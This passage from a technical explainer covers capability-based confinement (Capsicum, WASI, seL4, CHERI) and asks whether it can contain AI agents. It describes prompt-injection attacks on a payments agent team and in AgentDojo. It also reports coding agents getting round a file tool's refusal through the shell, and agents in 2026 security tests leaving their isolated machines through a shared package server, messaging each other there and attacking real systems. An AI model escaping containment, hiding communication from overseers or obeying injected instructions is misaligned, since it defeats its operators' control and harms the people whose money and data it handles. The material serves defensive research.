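Watson and colleagues also compared Capsicum with other systems' methods of sandboxing Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google bases Chrome. Chromium displays web pages in separate processes, and the sandbox restricts what those processes can do. The table shows how much code each sandbox took in 2010.

| System | Method | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
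| Windows | access control lists | 22,350 |
| Linux | seccomp | 11,301 |
| Linux | chroot, which confines a process to one folder | 605 |
| Mac OS X | Seatbelt, a set of path-based rules | 560 |
| Linux | SELinux | 200 |
| FreeBSD | Capsicum | 100 |

These figures make Capsicum look easier to adopt than it is for most programs, because Chromium's developers had already split the browser into processes that communicate by messages. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that 100 lines would not have been enough otherwise. The methods also differ in strength. For example, a sandboxed process on Windows could still contact servers on the internet.

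At that time, seccomp on Linux let a process do little more than read and write files that were already open. Chromium needed other system calls, so its developers redirected them to a trusted thread in the same process, using over a thousand lines of hand-written assembly. Linux later gained a more flexible version of seccomp, largely because of Chrome. A program now gives the kernel a small filter, and the kernel runs it on each system call to decide whether to allow the call.

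With these filters, Chrome's developers could run the page process with no access to files and very few system calls. The difficulty was that existing code still tried to open files. The developers had the kernel notify the process whenever the filter blocked a call, so that the process could send the request to a more privileged one. Fuchsia doesn't need this workaround because a request to open a file is already a message to another process.

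A seccomp filter can examine a system call's number and numeric arguments, but not the path that an argument points to. It can therefore stop the viewer from opening any files, but it cannot limit the viewer to the pictures folder, as a capability for that folder could.

Even experienced developers disagree about what a seccomp filter should allow. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) gave seven developers who had used seccomp one hour to sandbox a 115-line program that checks whether a server is reachable and logs the result. All seven wanted to allow only what the program needed, but they produced seven completely different sandboxes, one of which did not work. The working filters allowed between 9 and 27 system calls, and the developers added between 19 and 298 lines of code. Two developers allowed too much because they included calls the program makes only at startup.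 One of these two and one other developer forgot to allow the call the program uses to exit after an error.

Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge that seven people are too few to generalise from, but sandboxing is also rare in practice. They cite an earlier count in which fewer than 1% of packages on several Unix-like systems directly used seccomp, Capsicum or Pledge, a simpler mechanism from OpenBSD. *Threadbox* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the amount of code seccomp requires and the need to restructure programs. Developers may also lose users if they have to remove features, such as plug-ins, to make a sandbox work.

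Capsicum is only a partial solution for running existing software under capabilities. Watson and colleagues call programmability the largest single problem for their system and others like it. A developer has to split one program into several that exchange messages, which makes the software harder to write and debug, and then judge whether the split improves security.

### Compiling for WASI

WebAssembly began as a format for running compiled code in web browsers. A developer compiles a program written in a language such as C or Rust into WebAssembly, and a program called a runtime translates it into machine code on the user's computer. The translated program can access only its own block of memory and the functions that the runtime gives it, so it cannot make system calls. WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of functions that let such programs use files, clocks and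 other services outside a browser.

Suppose the viewer's developer compiles it for WASI, and Ana tells the runtime to give it her pictures folder. The runtime opens the folder before the viewer starts and puts a descriptor for it in the viewer's table. The WASI term for this is a pre-opened directory. When the viewer opens `/pictures/cat.jpg`, a library compiled into the viewer finds the descriptor for `/pictures` and requests `cat.jpg` from it, much as a Fuchsia program uses its namespace. The runtime rejects paths that lead out of the folder. If Ana gave the viewer no folder, it could not open any files.

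WASI can confine a hostile program because the runtime sets the limits, whereas Capsicum needs a trusted launcher to do so. But the boundary between the program and the runtime lies inside a single process, which on an ordinary system usually has all of Ana's access. An attacker who exploits a bug in the runtime's translation of the viewer could therefore gain that access. Putting the runtime inside a Fuchsia component or a Capsicum sandbox would limit the damage.

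Much like POSIX Lite, WASI requires somebody to recompile each program and replace the parts that depend on `fork` or other missing calls. In return, the same compiled program can run on any system with a suitable runtime.

### Running a guest system on seL4

seL4 has no files or user accounts of its own, and most ordinary software does not run on it directly. Developers who need such software, including the frameworks that run AI agents, can put a complete Linux system in a virtual machine. The Linux kernel then runs much as it would on a real computer. When it tries to use a device that seL4 has not given it, the processor passes control to seL4, which sends a message to a virtual machine monitor. This is an ordinary process that imitates the missing device.

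If the viewer runs in the guest and saves a picture, the guest's Linux kernel handles the `write` call. It chooses where the data should go on a virtual disk and writes blocks there. The monitor then uses its own capability to pass the blocks to a storage driver. These requests identify locations only by block number, so software outside the guest can limit the guest to one part of the disk but not to one folder. *RFC-0082* makes a similar point in explaining why Starnix does not use the Linux kernel. Linux turns a request to write a file into hardware instructions, whereas Fuchsia's developers wanted to pass the request to a Fuchsia file server.

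The confinement boundary is the whole virtual machine. Inside it, programs have their usual ambient authority, and a bug in Linux can let one of them take over the guest. An attacker who does this gets only what seL4 and the monitor allow the guest to use. A system can give each guest its own monitor, so that a bug in one monitor does not expose the other guests.

A project for DARPA, a US defence research agency, tested this arrangement on an unmanned helicopter. Professional attackers with full control of a Linux guest could not break into the rest of the helicopter's software. But virtual machines depend on additional kernel code, some of which has no proof, and the Intel flaw that seL4's developers fixed in July 2026 illustrates the risk. Ana could run every untrusted program in its own guest, but each guest would need its own Linux kernel and a share of the machine's memory.

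### Capabilities inside a program

All of these methods put a boundary around a process or something larger. Within a process, every part of a C program can normally use all the memory, because a pointer is a number that gives a location. If the viewer's picture decoder has a bug, a malformed picture can make it read or overwrite data that belongs to another part of the viewer. *Memory safety with CHERI capabilities* (Gutstein, 2022) reports that in 2019 Microsoft attributed about 70% of the vulnerabilities in its products to such errors.

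CHERI replaces these pointers with capabilities. Each one contains an address, the limits of the memory it covers and a set of permissions, and takes up 128 bits instead of a pointer's usual 64. An extra bit marks the capability as valid, and overwriting it with ordinary data clears that bit, as in the hardware that Saltzer and Schroeder described. A program can derive a capability for a smaller area of memory from one it already has, but not for a larger one.

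Suppose the decoder has a capability for a buffer of 4,096 bytes, and a malformed picture makes it write one byte more. An ordinary processor would let the extra byte overwrite whatever comes next in memory, but a CHERI processor stops the program before it writes that byte. The viewer's developer can also divide the program by giving the decoder capabilities only for the compressed picture and the output buffer. An attacker who takes over the decoder then cannot read the rest of the viewer's memory. The same technique could help protect Fuchsia drivers that share a process.

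CHERI's capabilities refer to memory, not to files or network connections. A viewer whose developer wants to steal Ana's photographs can stay within its own memory and send them out through ordinary system calls. The operating system still has to limit those calls, so CHERI complements the other methods. CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI processors, also includes Capsicum, as its manual shows.

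Memory that a program has finished using needs extra protection. If the viewer frees a buffer but keeps a capability for it, that capability still works after another part of the program starts using the same memory. Gutstein compared CHERI's protections with real attacks on iPhones and identified this as one of two main gaps. The other was that nobody had yet adapted modern language interpreters, such as those that run JavaScript. He built a system that searches a program's memory for capabilities to freed buffers and cancels them. It can do most of this while the program runs, which made pauses up to 11,000 times shorter than with an earlier method. He also adapted the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser and found the work comparable to adapting other software of its kind.

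Most programs need few changes. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) covers 15 teams that ported defence software to CHERI over 12 months, and describes the porting as "comparatively trivial" given the size of the programs. One library needed ten extra lines to set up the compiler and changes to 39 other lines. According to the paper, low-level software is likely to take more work, and CHERI could introduce new vulnerabilities.

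The larger pointers slow some programs down. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) measured memory access on Morello, a research processor from Arm that implements CHERI. The overhead was significant when the data fitted in the processor's cache but shrank as the data grew, and copying data was not notably slower. *BLACKOUT* (2025) reports an average overhead of 23.5%, but this includes an additional protection against leaking secrets through a program's behaviour, so the figure for CHERI alone should be lower.

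CHERI is unlikely to appear in laptops soon. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (November 2026) still describes the two best-known implementations, Morello and CHERIoT, as prototypes. Arm delivered Morello in 2021 as part of a British government programme. Microsoft Research designed CHERIoT for small embedded devices.

Developers will also need better tools and documentation. In *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025), nine C programmers tried to port an 89-line program to CHERI. All nine had read two introductory guides and could explain what a CHERI capability is. The task required changing the types of only five variables, and the compiler gave two warnings about the problems. Everyone resolved the first warning, but only six resolved the second and got the program to run.

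The programmers generally understood the warnings in theory but were unsure how to change the code. Most searched the guides for an identical example, and some tried changes at random, which Alhindi and Hallett call "floundering". Five were confident that the program would run despite the warnings and lose only CHERI's protection, but it would have stopped with an error. In a separate task, they reviewed three correct changes from a real CHERI project and one incorrect change. Only two accepted the incorrect one, but most also rejected two of the three correct ones.

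## Can a capability kernel confine AI agents?

A capability kernel can stop an AI agent from using any tool its owner did not grant, even if an attacker controls the agent's code. It cannot stop the agent from using a granted tool in ways the owner did not intend. The most direct evidence comes from Alhindi, who ran agents on seL4 and cut the rate of successful attacks from 48% to 7% by giving each agent fewer tools. Ordinary software can also restrict an agent's tools, but seL4 makes the restriction much harder to bypass.

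### How an agent works

An AI agent consists of a language model, a set of tools, and a program called a harness that connects them. Tools are functions that perform actions such as reading email, making a payment or running a command. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of the tools. If the model's reply calls a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again. This loop continues until the model replies without calling a tool. The model only produces text, so an agent can affect files, accounts and people only through its tools.

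Suppose Ana asks an agent to summarise her new email. The harness adds each email to the same conversation as her request, and the model cannot reliably tell her instructions from a stranger's. If an email contains an instruction to forward Ana's private messages to another address, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it as "a fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models.

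An agent that follows such a line is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Capabilities help less here than with the compiler, because a kernel cannot attach rights to individual sentences in a conversation. The model reads everyone's text together and then chooses among all its tools, and the kernel can only limit which tools it has.

### How people limit agents today

Many coding agents run on a developer's own computer with all the developer's access. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked in such agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks. They judged that 65 were missing, most of them protections, and that only 11 worked as they do in an operating system.

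The harness may limit an agent by requiring the user to approve risky actions, or by using a tool filter to remove tools that a task does not need. The agent's owner can also limit it from outside the harness by running it in a container or virtual machine and sending its network traffic through a proxy that forwards requests only to approved destinations.

Limits inside the harness are often easy to avoid. In thirteen experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found that when an agent's file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it with a shell command instead. The file tool made the check, but the process still had the user's access to the file. Helper agents inherited the permissions of the agent that started them. Li and colleagues tested whether each limit held, so their results do not show how often attackers get past one.

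In a capability system, if the process held no capability for the file, neither the file tool nor the shell could write to it.

Containers and virtual machines restrict the whole process, but everything inside them usually shares the same access. If a container holds both the part of an agent that reads email and the part that pays bills, an attacker who takes over one can use the other. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a harness does not provide isolation by itself. It advises companies to treat each tool as "a capability grant, not a convenience", and to test tools in combination. For example, a tool that reads private records and a tool that sends messages may each be acceptable alone, but together they make it possible to leak the records.

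### Boundaries that failed in 2026

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's security tests got out of the isolated virtual computers meant to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these computers had no direct internet access but could install software from a shared package server. The server failed as a boundary in two ways. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its design did not keep users apart, so agents could leave messages there for each other. The server could also access the internet to download packages, and agents used it to send other requests.

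Earlier sections described both kinds of failure. The messages travelled through an object that several programs could write to, like the tax tables in the confinement diagram. The forwarded requests made the server a confused deputy. A capability kernel would have permitted both if every agent had held a capability for that server. The proxy had a flaw, but giving agents access to the server was also a mistake, because it could do much more than install packages.

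A careful capability design might have prevented much of this. Each agent could have had a read-only capability for a set of approved packages, served by a program with no network connection. A separate program could have fetched new packages without accepting requests from agents. A diagram of the capabilities would also have shown that every agent was connected to the same server, although somebody would have needed to know that agents could write to it. The agents also exploited flaws in other shared systems. Narrower capabilities would have limited what they gained from each flaw but would not have removed the flaws.

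Anthropic's incidents involved a simpler failure. Its models attacked real companies' systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had connected the test machines to the internet. The models did not have to break through any isolation, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the machines had been isolated as intended. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the connection at the time.

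On Fuchsia or seL4, if someone forgets a setting, a program usually ends up without network access. Before a test of an AI agent, a tool could also search the list of grants for a network capability, which would catch a mistake made on the machine itself. But the agent may need a network to reach its practice target. If someone had connected that network to the internet elsewhere, the list would show only the expected grant.

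In both companies' incidents, the models took these actions while pursuing tasks their developers had given them, and none of the incidents began with prompt injection. A defense that only detects an attacker's text would not have helped, whereas a kernel blocks a forbidden call whatever the reason for it.

### A team of agents on seL4

The main example in Alhindi's study is a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. A coordinator takes requests from the user and divides up the work. An email agent reads messages from suppliers, and an invoice agent checks each invoice against the firm's orders and receipts. An approval agent approves payments, and a payment agent makes them. The lines below show which agents can hand work to each other.

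```
                     ┌── approval agent
user ── coordinator ─┼── payment agent
                     └── invoice agent ── email agent
```

The team has five tools: the mailbox, the firm's records, a calculator, a ledger that records who did what, and a simulated bank. Each agent and each tool runs in its own protection domain, which in seL4's Microkit is one program with its own memory and capabilities. In most agent software, they would all run in a single process.

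An agent calls a tool over a channel, and the kernel blocks the call unless the agent holds a capability for that channel. Suppose an email agent has only one channel, which leads to the mailbox. If an email contains an instruction to pay somebody, the agent cannot carry it out because it has no channel to a payment tool.

A channel to the whole bank would give most agents more access than they need, so Alhindi split the bank into four functions with a channel for each: checking its status, adding a payee, approving a payment and making a payment. The approval agent can't make payments and the payment agent can't approve them, so an attacker who wants to steal money has to influence both.

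The bank and the ledger must identify which agent is calling. An agent could put a false name in its message, so Alhindi uses badges. A badge is a number attached to a capability when the capability is created. The kernel delivers this number with every call, and the caller cannot change it. If an attacker takes over the invoice agent and tries to make it write to the ledger as the approval agent, the ledger still records the invoice agent as the caller.

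Agents hand work to each other through shared memory instead of channel calls, because a call makes the caller wait and a job may take several minutes. Each pair of agents that may work together shares two areas of memory. One agent writes tasks in the first area, and the other writes replies in the second. Each can only read the area that the other writes. An agent that tries to write anywhere else causes a fault, and the kernel reports it to a supervisor program, which leaves that agent stopped while the others continue.

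Each agent also gets 20 milliseconds of processor time per period. Once it has used that time, the kernel does not run it again until the next period starts. Tools have no processor time of their own and use the caller's, so an agent that floods the bank with requests uses up its own time and cannot take any from the other agents.

A team's designer writes a short policy file that lists each agent's tools and the agents it may work with. Alhindi's generator turns this into a system description, from which Microkit builds a system whose structure stays fixed after it starts. The payments team became 22 protection domains with 43 channels, and half of the domains are for drivers and networking. Microkit also produces a complete report of each domain's capabilities. The report has 60,207 lines even for this small team, so in practice people will review the policy file and use a program to check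 the report.

### Checking a team with the Rule of Two

Small grants to each agent can still add up to a dangerous team. To look for such combinations, Alhindi adapted a guideline that Meta wrote for single agents. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes text from people its owner does not trust.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
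- It can change something or send information out.

An email assistant with all three properties can read a malicious message, collect Ana's private mail and send it to the attacker. Ana could remove any one of them, for example by letting the assistant read mail only from close friends, or send mail only after she has checked the draft. If a job needs all three, Meta recommends that a person approve the agent's actions, but concedes that people may confirm warnings without reading them.

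In a team, the three properties may be spread across agents that pass text to each other. Alhindi's check looks for this before the system starts. It first uses the capability report to list every function each agent can call. It then labels a function U if it returns untrusted text, P if it returns private data, and C if it changes something or sends something out.

The check then draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can pass text to the second. The text can pass through a link for handing over work, or through a tool that the first agent writes to and the second reads, such as the ledger. R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach by following the arrows, and R(P) is the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if any agent is in both sets and has a function labelled C.

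| Agent | U | P | C | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | mailbox | – | – | keeps the rule | keeps the rule |
| Invoice | – | records | ledger | keeps the rule | breaks it |
| Coordinator | – | bank status | payees, ledger, stopping agents | keeps the rule | breaks it |
| Approval | – | records | approving, ledger | keeps the rule | breaks it |
| Payment | – | bank status | paying, ledger | keeps the rule | breaks it |

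Untrusted text enters through the email agent and can pass to the invoice agent and on to the coordinator. It can also reach the approval and payment agents through notes that the invoice agent writes in the ledger. R(U) therefore contains all five agents. Four of them break the rule because they can both read private data and change something.

Spreading the three properties among more agents would not fix this. Every link between agents carries text both ways, because the agent that does the work has to reply, so text that enters a group of linked agents can reach every member. A group that has all three properties therefore fails the check, however the designer divides them. The take-grant model gave a similar result for cooperating programs.

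Alhindi instead replaced the email agent with a small program that contains no model. It returns the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each email and discards the rest. No agent then reads text written by a stranger, and the team passes the check.

The check does not examine the new program. It stops tracing untrusted text there because Alhindi judged that the program passes on only checked fields. If the program copied the supplier's name from the email unchecked, someone could hide an instruction in the name. A person still has to read the program's code, though the code is far smaller than a language model.

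The solution also works only for jobs that need a few fixed fields. An agent that summarises customers' complaints, for example, has to read them in full. For such jobs, Alhindi suggests removing either private data or the ability to act from the agents that the text can reach.

Removing private data would not always stop an attack. For example, an attack that changes a supplier's bank account needs only untrusted text and the power to change the account. Meta's second property includes access to sensitive systems, which should cover a bank, but Alhindi's P label covers only functions that return private data. A team with no access to private data would pass Alhindi's check but could still send the firm's money to a thief.

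### Forty runs of each team

To test whether the path from the mailbox to the coordinator mattered in practice, Alhindi wrote a malicious email. It came from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the account. It contained a genuine invoice for a real order, a new bank account for the supplier, and an instruction for any AI assistant to update the bank's records before approving the invoice. The mailbox also held two legitimate invoices from other suppliers. The user asked the coordinator to process the mailbox, and Alhindi repeated this 40 times with each version of the team.

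| Outcome | Original team | Team with the new program |
|---|---|---|
| Note reached the coordinator | 23 | 0 |
| Coordinator changed a supplier's account | 7 | 0 |
| Team paid the attacker | 0 | 0 |

In one of the seven runs, the coordinator also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers. The attacker received no money in any run, because the approval agent had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. But the bank would have sent the next payment to the account now on its list.

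Chance alone would produce a difference as large as seven against zero in only about one in 85 such experiments. The zeros are unsurprising because the program that read the email discarded the note before any model could see it. The seven account changes are more informative because they show that an instruction could pass through two agents and still change what a third one did, even though the kernel enforced every limit correctly. The rates apply only to one email and one team, and a better-written note might have worked more often.

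### What AgentDojo measured

For a broader test, Alhindi used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks in a simulated world and plants attackers' instructions in what their tools return. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting. The banking setting has 16 user tasks and 9 attacks, for 144 cases, and the Slack setting, a workplace chat service, has 21 tasks and 5 attacks, for 105. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker wants it to send as much money as possible elsewhere.

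After the agent runs, AgentDojo's code checks the state of the simulated world to see whether the agent completed the task and whether the attack succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use another language model as the judge because the planted instruction might mislead that model too.

Alhindi ran these 249 cases three times in each of three arrangements. In the first, AgentDojo ran normally, without seL4. In the second, the agent ran in a protection domain with a channel for every function. In the third, the agent had channels only for the functions that AgentDojo's solution to the task uses. The model received the full list of functions in all three, so the last two differed only in which calls the kernel allowed.

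| | No seL4 | seL4, every function | seL4, only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 52% | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks done under attack | 46% | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks done without an attack | – | 68% | 58% |

Moving the agent to seL4 did not by itself protect it. The difference between 52% and 48% is probably just variation in the model's replies. With the restricted grants, the model attempted 2,095 calls to functions it did not have, and the kernel refused all of them.

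With every function available, 358 attacks had succeeded. Under the restricted grants, the kernel stopped 233 of these by blocking a call they needed. Another 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model not following the instruction that time, and 35 succeeded again. Seventeen attacks that had failed before also succeeded, for a total of 52 successes in 747 attempts.

All 52 attacks used only functions that the user's own task required. In about half of them, the agent had a capability to send money because it had a bill to pay, and it sent money to the attacker. The kernel checks whether an agent may call the payment function, but not who receives the payment.

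A human-like mistake by the agent can cause the same problem without any attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to expire and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a new contract.

Alhindi also tested a much stronger attacker, who controls all the code in the agent's protection domain. A script replaced the model and made every call that the attack required. The script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases when every function was available. The kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks (73%) when it enforced the restricted grants.

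The 73% is a better measure of the kernel's protection than the fall to 7%, because the script attempts every attack in full, whereas a model often abandons an attack or carries it out badly. In roughly a quarter of the cases, the task's own functions were enough to carry out the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found the same in 17% of cases across the whole benchmark, which also includes travel and office tasks.

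### What seL4 adds to a tool filter

Debenedetti and colleagues had already achieved a similar result without a special kernel. With their tool filter, the model chose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text, and the harness removed the others. The filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5% with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their experiment used a different model and all four parts of AgentDojo, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, most of the benefit in Alhindi's main test probably comes from having fewer tools, regardless of what enforces the restriction.

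Enforcement matters more when the attacker controls the agent's code. If a filter runs inside the harness, an attacker who takes over the harness can ignore the filter and call the tools directly. The script in Alhindi's test had the same control over the agent and still could not make those calls. A company could get some of this protection on Linux by running each tool as a separate service that checks its callers, but the protection would depend on the Linux kernel and the code that makes those checks.

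### Did the agents lose any useful ability?

Alhindi concludes that the restrictions did not significantly reduce task completion. Without an attack, agents completed 68% of tasks with access to every function and 58% with the restricted grants. The p-value was 0.267, so chance could easily explain the difference.

But the benchmark covered only 37 tasks. This kind of statistical test gives a p-value of 0.267 if 13 tasks had different results, with nine worse under the restrictions and four better. At least 11 of those 13 would have to be worse for the loss to be statistically significant. If the same pattern continued, a benchmark of about 85 tasks would probably show a significant loss.

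The results therefore do not establish that the restrictions leave performance unchanged. The observed loss was 10 percentage points, and the data fit a true loss of 20 points about as well as they fit no loss. The results under attack, 43% against 46%, come from many more cases, but those cases reuse the same 37 tasks, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

Some loss in task completion seems likely, because the model's list included functions that the kernel blocked. The model sometimes called a blocked function instead of an available one, and the task failed. Listing only the available functions should help, but Alhindi used the same list with and without the kernel to isolate the kernel's effect.

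Confinement may reduce task completion more when nobody knows in advance which functions a task needs. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested AgentDojo's tool filter with three models on banking tasks. The filter stopped every attack, but the share of tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%. Alhindi avoided this problem by taking the grants from AgentDojo's solutions, and describes this as a best case. A designer who has to choose the grants before seeing the tasks would probably allow more functions, and more attacks would then succeed.

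### Would the results hold for newer models?

Alhindi's agents all used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that follows injected instructions easily. When Sakib and colleagues put an attacker's text in a tool's output, the attack worked on GPT-4o mini in 44% of banking cases and 64% of Slack cases, but never on the newer GPT-5.4. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports similar progress at Anthropic, with attackers succeeding against Claude Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

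An attack rate of 48% would be unlikely with such a model, so restricting its tools would prevent fewer attacks. But newer models are not immune. When Sakib and colleagues moved the same text from a tool's output to its description, which the model reads before choosing a tool, it worked on GPT-5.4 in 18% of banking cases and 29% of Slack cases. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even a rate of 0.5% matters for an agent that reads email from anyone, because an attacker can easily send more malicious emails.

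The test with the script does not depend on the model, so its result should hold for newer models on the same tasks and grants. The kernel also treats a forbidden call the same way whether it comes from a tool's output, a tool's description or the model's own plan.

### What the prototype leaves open

The tested system was a debugging build of seL4 on an emulated Arm machine. seL4's proofs do not cover the scheduler it used on that kind of processor, and nobody has finished verifying the code that sets up a Microkit system. The experiments show that the design works, but the mathematical guarantees do not yet apply to it. Alhindi did not measure speed because timings from an emulated machine would reveal little about a real one.

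The agents also need to reach a model outside the seL4 system, which they do through a relay, a program on the host computer that adds the password for the model service and forwards each request. The relay cannot call tools, but it handles every conversation, including any private data. Alhindi's design has to trust the relay. Like the package server that failed at OpenAI, it accepts requests from agents and has its own network access, but its job is much narrower, which makes it easier to check. But if the model service could also fetch web pages on request, an attacker who controlled an agent might use the service to send data out.

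Ordinary agent software must be changed to run in a protection domain. Alhindi's agents use a small version of Python, and their tools are short C programs. A coding agent also needs a shell, compilers and other Linux programs, so it would have to run in a Linux guest and share the guest's access, unless somebody moved each important tool outside the guest.

The whole-team check works only if the designer knows the team's structure in advance. That assumption is reasonable for an accounts office, but widely used coding agents start helpers whenever a task seems to need them. seL4 allows such a team, but the list made before the system started would no longer show everything the agents could reach. The check would have to run again each time an agent created a helper or gave one a new capability.

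## Who decides what a program or an agent is given?

A kernel enforces grants, but a person or a trusted program must choose them. A user can grant access to a single file by picking it in a dialog. Choosing grants for an AI agent is harder, because the right grant often depends on text that nobody has read yet, and because permission to send money does not specify who may receive it. Researchers have tried to solve this with narrower capabilities and with systems that check the details of every call.

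### Granting a file by choosing it

Designers of capability systems call the trusted file dialog from the first section a powerbox. The powerbox shows Ana her files in its own window, which the word processor cannot read or click on. When Ana clicks a file, she both selects it and grants the word processor access to it.

Many people use powerboxes without knowing it. Apple's sandbox for Mac applications opens files this way, and a web page with an upload button receives only the file that its visitor picks. The method works less well when a program needs thousands of files, because the user will probably pick a whole folder and grant more access than any one task requires. The method also requires a user who is present and knows which file the program should have.

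When a program asks for approval instead, it has already chosen what it wants, and the user can only agree or refuse. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, argue that such requests tire people, who then tend to ignore them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn that attackers can also talk people into approving. Neither group measured how often people approve without reading, but the concern is plausible because refusing usually stops the work. A careless click in a powerbox, by contrast, opens the wrong file, which Ana will probably notice at once.

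Ana uses an agent partly to avoid making such choices. If she tells it to deal with this week's invoices, she has not named the suppliers or the amounts, so her request does not determine what the agent should be able to do.

### A capability to pay one supplier

In Alhindi's restricted tests on seL4, an agent with a bill to pay could still pay an attacker, because its capability for the payment function let it pay any recipient. A narrower capability can fix the recipient in advance.

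Suppose Ana's firm owes Harper Plumbing $480 for a repair. A small trusted program, the payer, holds the capability for the bank's payment function. The agent holds only a capability for the payer, which works like this:

```
account:   Harper Plumbing's account, copied on 3 March
remaining: 480.00
expires:   31 March

pay(amount):
    refuse if today is after 31 March
    refuse unless 0 < amount <= remaining
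    remaining = remaining - amount
    bank.send_money(account, amount)
```

The agent supplies an amount but no recipient, so an email with instructions to pay somebody else cannot redirect the money, even if the model tries to follow them. The $480 limit applies to the total, because a per-payment limit would allow any number of payments. The payer handles one request at a time and reduces the balance before it calls the bank, so two quick requests cannot each spend $480.

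Only a program that already has the bank's payment capability can derive this weaker one. The paying agent should not derive it, because it would then hold the stronger capability. An agent that reads suppliers' email would also be a poor choice, since an attacker could influence the grant it creates. Ana could create the grant herself by picking a supplier and a sum in a dialog like a powerbox. A program with no model in it could also create the grant from the firm's records.

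Either way, the sum should come from the firm's order for the repair, and the account from its list of suppliers. If the creator copied them from the invoice, an attacker could set both by sending a false one. The supplier list needs protection too, because one of Alhindi's agents changed an account in such a list after receiving an attacker's instruction. The payer copies the account number when Ana makes the grant, so a change to the list could redirect the payment only if it happened before then.

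The firm loses some flexibility. If the repair takes longer than planned and the bill comes to $520, somebody has to approve another $40. If Harper Plumbing really has changed banks, somebody has to confirm the new account, perhaps by phone, and issue a new grant. A firm with 300 invoices a month needs 300 grants. It could create them automatically from its orders, but then anyone who can place an order can also authorise a payment. A new supplier's first bill is the hardest case, because the account number may appear nowhere except on the bill.

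On seL4's Microkit, the payer would have to exist when the system starts, because the system's structure cannot change afterwards. But a trusted program could fill in the supplier and the sum later. Alhindi suggests a similar design as future work, in which a trusted protection domain checks arguments and no agent can bypass it.

### Is the agent still a confused deputy?

An agent that holds several capabilities and reads a stranger's email resembles Hardy's compiler. Capabilities arguably prevent the compiler's kind of confusion, which arose because the user supplied a file's name and the operating system supplied the right to write to it. In a capability system, whoever wants something done has to hand over the capability for it, and an email can carry only text. If Ana starts a separate agent for each job, with only that job's capabilities, the agent that reads her mail has no payment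 capability for a stranger to misuse.

The opposing argument is that capabilities only limit the damage. A programmer decided which line of the compiler would use which capability, and those lines stay the same whatever the user types. In an agent, the model chooses a capability while it runs, after reading the hostile text, and the call it produces does not record which sentence led to it. Using separate agents doesn't fully solve this, because an agent whose only job is to pay one bill can still pay an attacker who wrote the account number on the bill. Alhindi likewise concludes that capabilities limit the damage of such attacks "but do not prevent them".

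The second argument is stronger for agents as people build them today. A call such as `send_money(recipient, amount)` brings back the split that Hardy complained about, because anybody can write the recipient's name, while the right to pay comes from the agent. The payer removes that split by making the recipient part of the capability. But if the agent holds one capability for Harper Plumbing and another for an electrician, an email could still lead it to pay the electrician instead. The agent would still be confused, although the money could go only to suppliers Ana had approved. By the formal definition that Rajani and colleagues proposed, it would also fail, because the attacker can influence a payment that the attacker could not have made alone.

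To cure the confusion itself, something other than the model has to connect each capability to the purpose for which Ana granted it.

### Tracking where a value came from

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and others presented in 2025, does this by fixing the plan before any model reads hostile text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, a second model, which has no tools, extracts it. The interpreter stores the result in a variable that the first model does not read.

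If Ana asks CaMeL to pay the plumber's latest invoice, the plan might be to find the email, extract the account number and the amount, and call `send_money`. An instruction in the email to forward her private messages cannot add a step to the plan. The attacker can still change the account number, because the second model reads it from the email. CaMeL therefore attaches two tags to every value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that can refuse a payment if the recipient's account number came from an email.

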